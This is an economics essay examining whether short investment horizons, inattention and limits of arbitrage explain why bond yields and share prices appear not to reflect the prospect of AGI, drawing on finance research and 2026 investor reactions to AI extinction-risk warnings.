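DellaVigna and Pollet had good grounds for saying that investors had missed something, because they could check their population forecasts against later censuses and show that demand raised profits. Population forecasts can draw on government counts of births, but forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no comparable data behind them. An investor who ignores AGI may have read the same AGI forecasts as everyone else and found them unconvincing.

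Economists also disagree about whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates, whereas a rise in the number of children increases toy sales. Low bond yields could therefore mean that investors are overlooking AGI, doubt that it is coming, or hold an unusual view of its effects.

Sea-level rise is a closer comparison to AI risk, because scientists disagree about how far and how fast the seas will rise. Investors charged for the risk anyway, which suggests that uncertainty alone need not keep them from pricing a risk. But they could tell which school districts would flood, whereas they can't tell which borrowers AGI would ruin. They also haven't lived through an AI catastrophe that would make them take the danger seriously, as bondholders in the 1930s took the danger of war seriously after the First World War.

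Inattention to the distant future also explains less if AGI is close. In January 2023, many forecasts put transformative AI decades away, well beyond the four to eight years at which investors seemed to notice demographic change, so they could easily have overlooked it. But the AI Futures Project now expects automated AI researchers in 2027, and even an investor who looks only five years ahead would consider that date. If the demographic results apply to AI, investors who seem unworried about AGI before 2030 probably doubt the forecasts or expect a smaller effect on the economy.

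## How could short investment horizons keep a price wrong?

Someone who plans to sell a share next year should still care about what happens to the company in 2040, because the next buyer will pay less for a company with a worse future. This is the usual objection to the idea that short investment horizons distort prices. In *Herd on the Street*, Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) apply it to a trader who will sell in five minutes. That trader cares about the price then, which depends on the price expected five minutes later, and so on until the company pays out.

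If there is a one-in-five chance that AI ruins the $20 company after its tenth payment, the share is worth about $17.50. A buyer who keeps it for one year collects $1 and can then sell it for about $17.90, if the next buyer knows about the danger. Discounted at 8%, those two amounts are worth $17.50 today, so the one-year owner pays the same as someone who will never sell.

But if next year's buyers ignore the danger, they will pay $20.60, and a one-year owner who knows about it can still justify paying $20 today. The objection therefore works only if each owner expects the next one to take the danger into account. Economists have found several reasons why that may not happen.

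### Research has to pay for itself

The next buyer may not know about the danger because finding out costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) point out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Prices then could not reflect what that research would have found.

In their model, the return on a risky asset is θ + ε. Traders can pay a cost c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Those who don't pay can still watch the price, which rises when informed traders buy. However, the price also moves because the supply of the asset varies for unrelated reasons, so it reveals θ only imperfectly. As more traders pay for research, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. Traders stop switching when

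Var(return | price) / Var(return | θ) = e^(2ac),

where a is risk aversion. The left side compares the uncertainty of traders who see only the price with that of traders who did the research. If ac is 0.1, the first group faces a variance 22% larger. The more research costs, the less prices reveal.

This explains why prices never fully reflect the available information, but the model has only one period, so it can't explain why they would leave out information about the distant future in particular. The uninformed traders also allow correctly for what they don't know, so they don't repeat the same mistake every year. AI could stay mispriced only if many investors misjudged it, perhaps because they neglect slow change, as DellaVigna and Pollet suggest, and something stopped better-informed traders from correcting the price.

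### Waiting is expensive

One obstacle to correcting a price is the cost of waiting. Shleifer and Vishny (1990) observe in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms* that trading against an error costs less if the price can't stay wrong for long. Traders have limited capital, and they can't use money tied up in a ten-year trade for better opportunities that appear in the meantime. They will therefore accept the slow trade only if it promises a larger profit, so errors that take longer to correct must be larger.

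Suppose a share is worth $100 but sells for $80, a mispricing of 20%. For simplicity, its true value stays at $100. Holding the share costs a trader 4% a year beyond its normal return. That cost could be interest on borrowed money, the expense of hedging other risks or the profit the trader could have earned elsewhere.

| Years until the price corrects | Purchase price plus holding costs | Profit per share | Purchase price at which the trade breaks even |
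|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $83.20 | $16.80 | $96.15 |
| 5 | $97.33 | $2.67 | $82.19 |
| 10 | $118.42 | −$18.42 | $67.56 |

Traders who expect a correction within a year will buy a share whenever it is more than 4% underpriced, but if they expect to wait ten years, they will buy only when it is more than 32% underpriced. They may therefore leave a smaller error uncorrected even if they have thought carefully about the distant future.

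An investor who uses their own money and has no better use for it doesn't face these costs, and would earn an extra 2.3% a year by buying at $80 and waiting ten years. If enough people did this, they would correct the price. But each of them would probably buy only a little, because an extra 2.3% a year is a small reward for holding a share that could easily lose a third of its value in the meantime.

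Traders also don't always have to wait for the event itself to profit. They can profit when other investors change their minds, which can happen much sooner. In February 2026, investors marked down software companies within weeks because of losses that AI might cause years later. A trader who had bet against those companies in January could profit before AI replaced their products.

### A trader who needs a successor

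Traders who can't hold a position until the event they expect depend on someone else to move the price before they sell. Dow and Gorton (1993), in *Arbitrage Chains*, model traders with limited horizons who may have private information about a distant event. A trader with good news buys only if another informed trader is likely to push up the price before the first must sell. That second trader may need a third, and so on, so the chain of informed traders has to extend to the event.

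This invented example shows how the chain can break. A share trades at $100, and an event will make it worth $120. Each trader can hold the share for one year, trading costs $3, and there is a 50% chance each year that another informed trader arrives.

- One year before the event, an informed trader buys and collects the whole $20, for a profit of $17.
- Two years before, the trader needs a successor. If the successor's purchase would raise the price by $10, the expected gain is $5, which still covers the $3 cost.
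- Three years before, a successor's purchase would raise the price by only $5, because other investors find it less convincing so far ahead. The expected gain is $2.50, so the trader does nothing.
- Four years before, a trader knows that nobody will act the following year, and does nothing either.

The price therefore stays at $100 until two years before the event, even if informed traders have known about it for a decade. Dow and Gorton conclude more generally that traders with limited horizons do not act on their information until the event is close enough.

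Whether traders act on a wrong price can also depend on what they expect other traders to do. Jann (2015) models informed traders who are judged on short-term results, so they trade only if they expect the price to correct soon. If they all expect the others to hold back, the price can stay wrong, then correct suddenly when those expectations change. The fall in software shares after Citrini's scenario somewhat resembles such a correction, because the post contained no new data. The later recovery fits less well, unless investors had good reasons to change their minds again.

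### Studying what everyone else studies

Short horizons can also affect what traders choose to learn. In Froot and colleagues' model, an asset's final payout is the sum of two unknown amounts, *a* and *b*, and each trader has time to study only one. For an AI chipmaker, *a* might be next quarter's sales and *b* the effect of AGI on its business in the 2030s.

The traders place their orders at the same time, but half go through on the first day and half on the second. All of them sell on the third day. A trader who studied a and bought on the first day gains when others who studied a buy on the second day and raise the price. The only trader to study b gains nothing unless the payout becomes public before the third day, because nobody else's trades make the price reflect b.

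Which fact traders study depends on the chance that the truth comes out before they sell. If it is certain to, they divide between a and b in the way that makes prices most informative, but if it never does, they all study the same one. In an example with 20 traders and equally useful facts, they split evenly when the chance is 25% but crowd towards one fact when it is 5%. At 0.5%, most of them may study something unrelated to the asset's value, as long as enough others do the same.

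Froot and colleagues accept that new informed traders would remove the crowding if they were sure to arrive on the third day, buy from the old ones and hold the asset until it paid out. But they think newcomers are more likely to have short horizons themselves. Suppose a company always has ten research projects under way, and the result of one becomes public each year. Someone who studies a neglected project gains only if that project's result comes out or the next group of traders happens to choose it. If both are random, the chance of gaining is about one in five.

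The condition for crowding seems realistic for AGI, because a fund manager who sells within a year is unlikely to see convincing evidence about the economy of 2035 before selling. But prices in the model already reflect all public information, and anyone can read the AI Futures Project's forecasts for free. The model therefore explains why few analysts do original research on AGI better than it explains why investors would ignore published research. It also can't explain DellaVigna and Pollet's result that public birth figures predicted returns, because nobody in the model can use public information to predict prices.

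### Clients who leave after a loss

Even traders who are sure that a price will correct may have to sell before it does. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) study professional traders who invest other people's money. The traders know what an asset is worth, but their clients don't understand the trade and judge the traders by their returns. The price is certain to reach the true value eventually, but other investors may become even more pessimistic first.

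If they do, the trade loses money and clients withdraw some of what remains. This can be reasonable when clients can't tell whether the loss was bad luck, in which case the trade now offers a larger profit, or a sign that the trader is incompetent.

In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, scaled up to an asset worth $100, the price starts at $90 and falls 15% to $76.36 when pessimism deepens and the traders' clients withdraw money. The price would have fallen to $77.14 if clients had neither withdrawn nor added money, and to $80 if they had replaced the traders' losses. Withdrawals therefore account for only 78 cents of the fall. Most of the gap between the price and the asset's value remains because the traders never had enough money to close it.

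The example assumes that clients withdraw only an extra 20 cents for each dollar lost. Suppose instead that they withdraw half of what is left after a 15% loss. A fund spends $80 million on a million shares, each worth $100 but priced at $80. A year later the price has fallen to $68. A full correction would now return 47%, up from 25%, but the clients withdraw $34 million, so the manager has to sell 500,000 shares. When the price reaches $100, the remaining shares are worth $50 million. With the $34 million already withdrawn, the clients have $84 million, a gain of 5% instead of the 25% they would have made by leaving their money in the fund.

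Holding costs of 4% a year turn this gain into a loss. If the correction comes after five years, the fund loses $7.6 million, whereas it would have made $2.7 million without the withdrawals. It loses $1.2 million even if the correction comes after two years.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients who reacted this strongly would leave traders who had invested everything at the start with no money to invest. The price would then fall to $60, the same price as if nobody knew the asset's true value. Traders who see this danger keep some cash, which makes the price less accurate from the start. In the original example, where clients react mildly, a 50% chance of deeper pessimism lowers the initial price from $90 to $87.43.

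Something similar happened with American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. As prices fell, many investors who specialised in cheap shares bought heavily. Prices kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares later did very well, but Shleifer and Vishny report that many of these investors' funds did not survive long enough to benefit. Gromb and Vayanos (2017) describe how, in 1998, hedge funds that had bet that the prices of similar assets would converge lost heavily when the prices moved apart. The funds then sold positions they still considered profitable.

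The main objection is that funds can stop clients from withdrawing, spread their money over several trades or rely on newcomers to buy when others must sell. Shleifer and Vishny reply that clients dislike being stuck with a bad manager. In 1993, closed-end funds, whose investors can't withdraw their money, held only $20 billion of the $6 trillion of US shares. Lenders can also demand repayment before clients ask for their money back, and outsiders often lack the knowledge to take over a specialised trade. This reply is convincing for obscure assets in a crisis, but less so for Treasury bonds, which thousands of institutions already understand.

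Still, a bet on rising real yields could have tested any client's patience. The US 30-year real yield fell enough between October 2023 and September 2024 to raise the price of a 30-year inflation-linked bond with a single payment by about 18%. A fund that had sold such bonds short would have made a heavy loss within a year, although yields later rose. If half its clients had left in September 2024, it would have closed half of the bet near the worst time.

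A bet on AGI is also riskier than the trade in Shleifer and Vishny's model, where the traders know the asset's true value and when the price will reach it. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how it will affect interest rates, so a client who sees losses has more reason to doubt the manager. Money may also be worth little by the time the bet pays off.

### Short-sighted managers are a different problem

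Short-sighted company managers are a separate problem from short-sighted investors, because managers can neglect the future even when share prices are correct. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* (Froot, Perold and Stein, 1991) explains that in a perfect market, announcing a valuable project raises the share price at once, even if the project takes many years to pay off. Managers would then have no reason to worry about owners who sell quickly. This assumes that prices reflect all available information about the distant future and that shareholders know as much about the company as its managers do. If only the second assumption is wrong, investors can price the company correctly while its managers still sacrifice its future.

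Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, shows how. Investors use this year's earnings to forecast later ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that investors can't easily distinguish from ordinary costs, such as extra staff to look after customers. They care partly about today's share price, perhaps because they will sell some shares or fear a takeover. They therefore reject such spending unless its return is at least h, where

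1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − w) × (1 + wk/r).

Here r is the discount rate, w is the fraction of their shares that managers will sell now, and k is how much investors raise their forecast of each future year's earnings when current earnings rise by $1. If r is 8%, w is 5% and k is 0.2, then h is 28%. Managers would therefore turn down an investment that returns 20% a year, even though shareholders require only 8%.

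Investors know that managers inflate earnings, so they subtract the expected amount and reach the correct price. But a manager who stopped would look worse than the others, because investors would subtract the same amount from honest earnings. Managers therefore keep inflating earnings, and the company loses value even though investors price it correctly.

The mechanism should be weak in young AI companies, because current earnings are a poor guide to their future and k is close to zero. It also shouldn't affect data centres much, since investors can see them and recognise the spending as an investment. Heavy spending by the hyperscalers is therefore poor evidence that their managers also look far ahead in less visible decisions, such as how much to spend on staff training.

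Later research supports the idea that managers respond to short-term pressure. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) found that companies that only just meet analysts' profit forecasts have slower growth in research spending and innovate less afterwards. Investors' horizons can contribute to the problem. In *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023) found that companies with long-term projects invest more when investors get better long-term information. But a company's neglect of its future does not by itself show that its shares are mispriced, and shares in a company that invests heavily in AI may still be mispriced.

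### How to test the explanation

If short horizons keep prices wrong, errors should be larger when traders expect to wait longer for a correction. In the worked example, the largest error that traders will tolerate rises from 4% when they expect to wait one year to 32% when they expect to wait ten. The price of a two-year bond should be nearly right, because the bond repays its owner in two years whatever other investors think. The largest errors should be in the prices of long-term bonds and shares in companies whose profits are far in the future.

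The same example shows how large an error the cost of waiting can explain. An investor who buys a ten-year claim at $67.56 and receives $100 at the end earns 4% a year, exactly the holding cost. For a bond with a fixed repayment date, the cost of trading against an error in the yield can explain an error no larger than that annual cost, whatever the maturity. Treasury bonds are among the cheapest assets to trade, so this cost alone could explain only a small error in their yields. It probably couldn't explain an error of 2.3 percentage points, the amount that even odds of AGI should add to a 30-year yield. A larger error would require another cause, such as investors' fear of losses and withdrawals before the bond matures.

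Risk of this kind should matter most for trades that pay off slowly. Shleifer and Vishny report that a portfolio of cheap American shares beat the S&P 500 in only about 60% of single years, but did so much more reliably over five-year periods. If each year is independent, a 60% chance over one year becomes about 71% over five. A manager whose clients judge them each year therefore has about a 40% chance of disappointing them, even with a strategy that usually works. Franzoni (2026) explains that temporary swings in demand would not affect today's price if investors could hold their positions to the end.

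Errors should also shrink as the event approaches. If the error is always as large as traders' costs allow, the share worth $100 will sell for $67.56 ten years before the correction, $82.19 five years before and $96.15 one year before. Its owner earns an extra 4% a year even if no news arrives. In Dow and Gorton's model, by contrast, the price hardly moves until the event is close enough for traders to act.

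If investors were instead right to consider AGI unlikely, prices would rise or fall as evidence arrived, in a direction nobody could have predicted. Economists could distinguish the two patterns by averaging over many similar events, as DellaVigna and Pollet did with demographic change, but AGI will arrive at most once. Real yields have risen since 2023, as they would if a pricing error were shrinking, but this is weak evidence because many other forces have moved yields.

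DellaVigna and Pollet's results fit the first two predictions, but inattention would produce the same results. To distinguish short horizons from inattention, economists need to look at who owns the assets.

If short horizons cause mispricing, the errors should be larger where owners must sell quickly or answer to impatient clients. Shleifer and Vishny also predict that funds with long track records will earn more than new ones, because their clients are more likely to stay after a loss. Inattention alone gives no reason to expect either result.

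A simple comparison of owners could still mislead, because short-term investors may prefer volatile companies that are hard to value. The shares they own would then be mispriced more often even if their horizons had no effect. A better test would use a change in horizons that has nothing to do with the assets, such as a new rule on how quickly clients can withdraw their money. If pricing errors in the same shares shrank after clients had to give a year's notice, short horizons would be a much more likely cause.

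## Are institutional investors in fact short-sighted?

It is hard to measure how far ahead institutions look, because an institution can own a share for decades without anyone there thinking about the company's distant future, while a trader who plans to sell next month may study that future closely. The usual measures can give conflicting results for the same investor.

### How to measure a horizon

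The best-known measure of short-sightedness is the average holding period, which is the number of shares in existence divided by the number traded each year. FCLTGlobal's *Corporate short-termism is a frustratingly slippery idea* gives a 2010s figure of 200 days for S&P 500 companies.

A few fast traders can make the average holding period short on their own. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Long-term owners hold 95 of them for ten years each, and traders hold the other five for ten days each. The long-term owners sell 9.5 shares a year and the traders sell 182.5, for a total of 192. The average holding period is therefore 100/192 of a year, or about 190 days, even though 95% of the shares are held for ten years.

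Economists can avoid this problem by measuring each institution separately. In the United States, institutions that manage more than $100 million must report their shareholdings every quarter. *Identifying and Attracting the "Right" Investors* (Bushee, 2004) used these reports to calculate how quickly institutions trade and how large their stakes are. The table gives the paper's figures for three investors in 2001.

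| Investor | Share of portfolio sold each quarter | Stocks held continuously for two years | Average stake in a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric Investors, a quantitative fund manager | 73.7% | 25.1% | 0.4% |
| CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees | 8.0% | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company | 0.6% | 75.0% | 10.9% |

Even these figures need careful interpretation, because CalPERS must mostly have trimmed its holdings rather than sold them completely. It kept 98% of its stocks for two years. If it had picked 8% of them at random each quarter and sold them completely, it would have kept only about half.

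Another measure is the period over which clients judge a manager. A pension fund may need its money in 2050 but review its outside managers every quarter. In a 2004 British survey, two thirds of fund managers who responded agreed that their contracts with clients encouraged short-termism, but only a third of pension funds did. *The Short Long* (Haldane and Davies, 2011) cites the survey but relies mainly on share prices. Haldane and Davies estimate the discount rate investors must have applied to distant payments, and ask whether it was too high. This is the most direct way to find out whether prices are wrong, but it requires a model of the right discount rate, so it is subject to the joint hypothesis problem.

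### Do institutions make companies neglect the future?

Bushee calls institutions that trade quickly and hold small stakes "transient". They made up 31% of US institutions between 1983 and 2002. Another 61% were "quasi-indexers", which hold small stakes in many companies but seldom sell, as CalPERS did. The remaining 8% were "dedicated" institutions like Berkshire Hathaway, which hold large stakes for a long time.

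*The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (Bushee, 1998) examines companies that could prevent an impending fall in profits by spending less on research and development. Companies with more institutional owners were less likely to cut this spending. Bushee's explanation is that professional investors can tell when a company has raised its profits by cutting useful research. However, managers were more likely to make the cut if fast-trading institutions owned an extremely large part of the company.

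*Short-Term Investors, Long-Term Investments, and Firm Value* studies companies that had just joined the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies. It finds that those that gained many transient owners, meaning investors who trade often, cut long-term investment and reported higher short-term earnings, compared with those that gained few. This comparison is fairer than one between unrelated companies because all of them had just joined the same index, but transient owners may still have preferred companies that were about to cut investment anyway.

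Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compared listed US companies with private ones, which usually have few owners and no market share price. They used data from 2001 to 2011 and matched each listed company with a private company of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. Private companies also responded more to new opportunities. When sales growth rose by ten percentage points, they increased investment by about 1.2% of assets, while listed companies increased it by 0.3%.

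Private companies may differ from listed ones in many ways, so the economists looked for signs that the stock market itself was responsible. In industries where share prices didn't react to earnings news, listed companies responded to opportunities as strongly as private ones did. Their response was weaker in industries where prices reacted more. Companies that went public without raising new money also became less responsive afterwards. Short-termism would produce both results, and they are hard to explain by wastefulness among private owners.

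The study has two limitations that matter for AI. Its data on private companies don't include research spending, which is often the investment that takes longest to pay off. The result also doesn't hold for the largest tenth of listed companies, which responded more strongly to opportunities than private companies did. The hyperscalers belong to this group, so the study is not evidence that shareholders stop them from investing for the long term.

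Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales found in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (2008), an early version of their 2013 paper, that institutions encourage innovation. They studied 803 large US companies in the 1990s and counted each company's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. When institutions owned ten percentage points more of a company, its weighted patent count was about 7% higher. Research spending was only slightly higher, so most of the gain came from better results for each dollar spent.

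They argue that a manager who tries something new may fail through bad luck and lose the job. A large institution has a reason to find out whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so managers have less to fear from taking the risk. In line with this, boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive after a fall in profits if institutions owned a large part of the company.

Institutions may also prefer to buy innovative companies. Aghion and colleagues tried to rule this out using S&P 500 membership, which raises institutional ownership by about nine percentage points because many funds follow the index. The estimated effect of institutional ownership on patents became larger. But when they compared kinds of institution, quasi-indexers had no effect, while transient and dedicated institutions had equally positive effects. Joining an index should mainly attract owners who resemble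 quasi-indexers, so it isn't clear why it would lead to more patents.

The positive effect of transient institutions also seems to contradict Bushee's result. Both could be correct, because Bushee looked only at companies about to report lower profits, whereas Aghion and colleagues looked at large companies in all circumstances. Transient institutions might usually favour innovation but still frighten a manager who is about to miss an earnings target. Other research hasn't settled the matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Transient Institutional Investors Really Impede Innovation?* (2023) lists studies that link short-term owners to less innovation, and theoretical work by Alex Edmans that suggests the opposite.

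### Forty years of warnings

If companies had been neglecting their future for decades, their profits should eventually have suffered. Kaplan (2018), in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, notes that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for at least forty years, yet corporate profits have not eroded. An article from Chicago Booth quotes Robert Hayes and William Abernathy of Harvard, who were already making this accusation in the early 1980s.

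Critics often point to the money that companies return to shareholders. FCLTGlobal's article reports that non-financial S&P 500 companies spent 56 cents of each dollar of operating cash flow on dividends and share buybacks, and 44 cents on capital investment. Kaplan replies that companies also raise new money by borrowing and selling shares. After subtracting that money, he puts payouts at only around 20% of after-tax profits.

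Kaplan's argument is persuasive against the claim that short-termism has ruined American business. It's weaker against the claim that companies would have done better with more patient owners, because nobody can observe the profits they would have made. Profits can also stay high because companies face little competition. And a start-up funded by venture capital can replace a company that neglects its future, in which case the economy may lose little.

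The consultancy McKinsey tried to measure what companies lose by being short-termist. It labelled 73% of about 600 companies short-termist, based on habits such as investing little and always meeting quarterly profit forecasts. Profits at the other 27% grew by 36% more on average between 2001 and 2014. But companies with fast-growing profits can afford to invest more and have less reason to make their accounts look better, so their growth may have caused their long-term habits rather than resulted from them.

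### Do institutions undervalue distant profits?

As Stein's model shows, a company's neglect of its future doesn't prove that investors misprice its shares, so that claim needs separate evidence.

In *Do Institutional Investors Prefer Near-Term Earnings Over Long-Run Value?*, Bushee (2001) divided the value of each company into three parts: the capital it already had, the extra profits that analysts expected over the next four years, and everything after that. He used 10,380 annual observations of US companies from 1980 to 1992. Institutions as a whole showed no significant preference for companies with more of their value in the next four years.

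Transient institutions preferred companies whose prices depended more on near-term profits, but the preference was small. Suppose two companies are alike, except that profits more than four years away account for 33 percentage points more of one company's price. Bushee estimates that transient institutions would own about 0.6 percentage points less of that company. On average, they owned 7.2% of a company.

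Bushee then tested whether this preference affected prices. In the 10% of companies with the most ownership by transient institutions, near-term profits had too much weight in share prices and later profits had too little. Over the next two to three years, shares with a lot of near-term value did worse than they should have and shares with a lot of distant value did better, as happens when investors gradually correct a mistake. He found no such correction in the market as a whole, where returns tended to go the other way.

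The Russell 2000 study provides some support, since share prices rose after short-term investors arrived and later fell back. But Yan and Zhang, in *Institutional Investors and Equity Returns*, found that shares tended to do well after short-term institutions bought them, and that the gains did not later reverse. The same was not true of shares bought by long-term institutions. Yan and Zhang conclude that short-term institutions may be better informed, and those institutions' trades did predict earnings surprises. An investor can be good at predicting next year's earnings and still know nothing about the 2030s, so this result contradicts Bushee's less than it might seem to.

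Haldane and Davies make a much broader claim. Andrew Haldane was then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England. Together with Davies, he estimated a number x for 624 British and American companies, using the formula

price = Σ xᵏ × (expected payment in year k) / (1 + discount rate)ᵏ.

If x is 1, investors discount the future correctly. If x is 0.95, they undervalue a payment by an extra 5% for each year they have to wait. The estimate was 1.001 for the ten years from 1985, which suggests no short-termism, and 0.938 for the ten years from 1995. A dollar due in thirty years is worth 8.7 cents at a discount rate of 8.5%, but investors with an x of 0.938 would pay only 1.3 cents for it.

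An error this large is hard to believe. At an x of 0.938, the $20 company from the earlier examples would sell for about $8, and anyone who bought and kept its shares would earn 15% a year instead of 8%. The extra seven points are well above the 4% holding cost in the earlier example of traders waiting for a price to correct. Many pension funds and wealthy families could have bought and waited, and they are unlikely to have all missed such an opportunity in most large companies for ten years.

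The result also depends on how Haldane and Davies combined the data. When they estimated x separately for each of the twenty years, the average was 0.9935. The estimate was significantly below 1 in nine of the years, eight of them in the second decade.

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, objects that savers may reasonably want a higher annual return for waiting longer (IEA's *Are financial markets ‘short-termist’?*). Changes to British taxes and benefits had made long-term saving less attractive, so the extra return savers wanted could also have grown. The objection is only partly right, because Haldane and Davies let the safe interest rate vary with the length of the wait, though they assume that the reward for a company's risk stays constant. That reward averaged 5.9% a year in their data, and it would have to more than double to explain the whole result.

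Another problem is that the second decade included the internet boom, when investors paid enormous prices for companies that had never made a profit. Haldane and Davies nevertheless estimate an x of 0.892 for technology companies in those years, which would make investors more short-sighted about technology than about almost any other industry. More likely, the model failed to capture what investors expected.

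High prices for distant profits are also the simplest evidence against short-termism. Kaplan points out that US shares were expensive relative to current earnings in 2018, so investors must have expected growth. Suppose large companies pay out 2.5% of their share price each year, including buybacks, and investors require a return of 8%. Payments then have to grow by 5.5% a year to justify the price, and those more than ten years away account for 79% of it. Investors who ignored everything beyond the next few years would not pay so much. Actual investors may still be wrong about the distant future, and many may assume that recent growth will continue because they have no better forecast.

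### Who sells in a crisis?

There is better evidence that short horizons distort prices temporarily. Cella, Ellul and Giannetti (2013), in *Investors' Horizons and the Amplification of Market Shocks*, found that institutions with short trading horizons sell more of their shares during market turmoil than those with long ones. Shares held mostly by short-term institutions therefore fall further, then recover more.

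In an earlier version, Cella and colleagues used the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 as their test. The bankruptcy was a good choice because it hit the whole market at once and had little to do with which institutions owned a particular company. If short-term investors had sold because they knew something bad about these companies, the shares should have stayed down, but they later recovered.

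The result held after the economists accounted for client withdrawals, so some institutions apparently sell even when their clients stay, unlike the traders in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Cella and colleagues explain that investors with long horizons can wait for prices to recover, while those who planned to sell soon anyway may not want to risk waiting.

Short-term owners could therefore make AI shares fall more steeply than the news justifies. But the study is about how quickly prices recover from a shock, and an institution that panics in a crisis may have valued the distant future correctly beforehand.

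### How the kinds of institution differ

The arrangements below are typical, though individual funds vary a great deal.

| Institution | What the manager is paid for | Usual evaluation period | Who can take money out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | Running the fund, for a small percentage of assets | Continuous comparison with the index | Clients, on any trading day |
| Active mutual fund | A percentage of assets, often with a bonus for beating a benchmark | One to five years | Clients, on any trading day |
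| Hedge fund | A percentage of assets plus a share of profits, often around 20% | Months to a year | Clients, after a notice period and sometimes a minimum stay |
| Pension fund | Salaries for its own staff, a percentage of assets for outside managers | Quarterly reviews, with decisions about managers often based on three to five years | Mainly pensioners, as their payments fall due |
| Insurer | Earning more than it has promised to policyholders | A year, because of accounts and capital rules | Policyholders, often at a cost |
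| Sovereign wealth fund | Salaries, sometimes with a bonus for beating a benchmark | One year to several years | The government |

Index funds hold shares for a very long time but do no research on individual companies, so they can't correct a wrong price. Active mutual funds do this research, but their clients can leave at any time. Hedge funds have the most freedom to make unusual bets, including by selling short, but the way their managers are paid makes slow bets unattractive. If a hedge fund loses 4% a year for five years and then gains 60%, a client who stays ends up 30% ahead before fees, but the manager earns no share of profits for the first five years.

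Pension funds, life insurers and sovereign wealth funds seem best able to invest for the long term, since they won't need much of their money for decades. But their managers often face shorter deadlines. An insurer must satisfy its regulator every year, even if it owes nothing until 2050, and a pension fund may hand its money to an outside firm that worries about its next review. A government can also suddenly need the money in its sovereign wealth fund, for example when oil prices fall.

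In Bushee's data, an institution's legal form is a poor guide to its behaviour. His category of investment advisers includes mutual funds and firms that manage money for others.

| Legal form, 1983–2002 | Transient | Quasi-indexer | Dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 11% | 77% | 12% |
| Insurance companies | 25% | 64% | 11% |
| Investment advisers | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Pension funds and endowments | 30% | 63% | 7% |

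Nearly a third of pension funds and endowments traded quickly, almost as large a share as among advisers. Banks traded least but, like transient institutions, they preferred near-term profits. Bushee attributes the banks' preference to their strict legal duties, because a court may judge a bank by whether each investment looked safe. He found no sign that it distorted prices.

Most patient institutions also have little reason to study a company's distant future. CalPERS owned nearly 2,000 stocks in 2001, with an average of $21.6 million in each. If a research project costing $200,000 raised the value of one such holding by 1%, CalPERS would gain only $216,000. Berkshire Hathaway had over $1 billion in its average holding, so the same 1% would be worth more than $10 million, but institutions with large, stable stakes are rare.

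### Impatience can't explain low bond yields

The evidence does not support the claim that institutions in general are short-sighted. There is better evidence that managers may cut long-term spending to protect this year's earnings when fast traders own a lot of their company. The evidence that such owners also cause mispricing is weaker. It comes mostly from companies where fast traders are unusually important, and the mispricing seems to disappear within a few years.

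Even if institutions were too impatient, their impatience would not explain why bond yields in 2023 looked too low to reflect the prospect of AGI. Impatient investors pay too little for payments far in the future, so they would make long-term bonds too cheap and their yields too high. They would also undervalue AI companies whose profits lie mostly in the 2030s, but few people think AI shares are too cheap.

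If investors are overlooking AGI, their forecasts are therefore more likely to be wrong than their discount rates. An analyst can give full weight to a company's profits in 2040 but assume that the economy will still look much like today's. Bushee, Haldane and Davies did not test for this mistake, because they studied how investors value expected profits, not whether those expectations leave out a possible transformation. Giving fund managers longer contracts might not correct it unless they used the extra time to study AI.

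## How do large institutions treat AI risk?

In the second week of September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxson resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, backed Coxson and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about the successors they may help build.

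Phillips (2026) reported in *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy* that AI stocks hardly reacted and that Nvidia fell by 1.4%. Nvidia often moves that much in a day for no obvious reason.

If investors had seen no danger before that week and then accepted a 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, the $20 company from the earlier examples would have fallen 8%, to about $18.40. Under the simple bond formula, the ten-year real yield would have risen by about one percentage point, but its monthly average rose by only about a quarter of a point in September. Few investors could have adopted Hubinger's estimate that week, though some may already have held a similar one.

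### Why the analysts' answers prove little

Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" when Axios asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and added that the question doesn't necessarily come up in meetings (Peck 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

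Singh's argument can be correct even if the danger is real. A 10% chance of extinction lowers shareholders' expected payments by 10%, but an AI company would make up for this if its profits were 11% higher in the futures where people survive. A supermarket would not earn those extra profits, so frightening news should help AI shares relative to others.

Other investors expected the danger to affect prices less directly. Paul Kedrosky said some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute other shareholders. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far more worried about operational and security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

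None of these answers shows that prices are wrong. Analysts mostly compare companies, and Andrews and Farboodi's formula implies that extinction risk alone hardly changes the relative prices of shares that pay out over similar periods. Analysts can therefore ignore the risk, even if it is 10%, and so can fund managers whose clients compare their results with an index.

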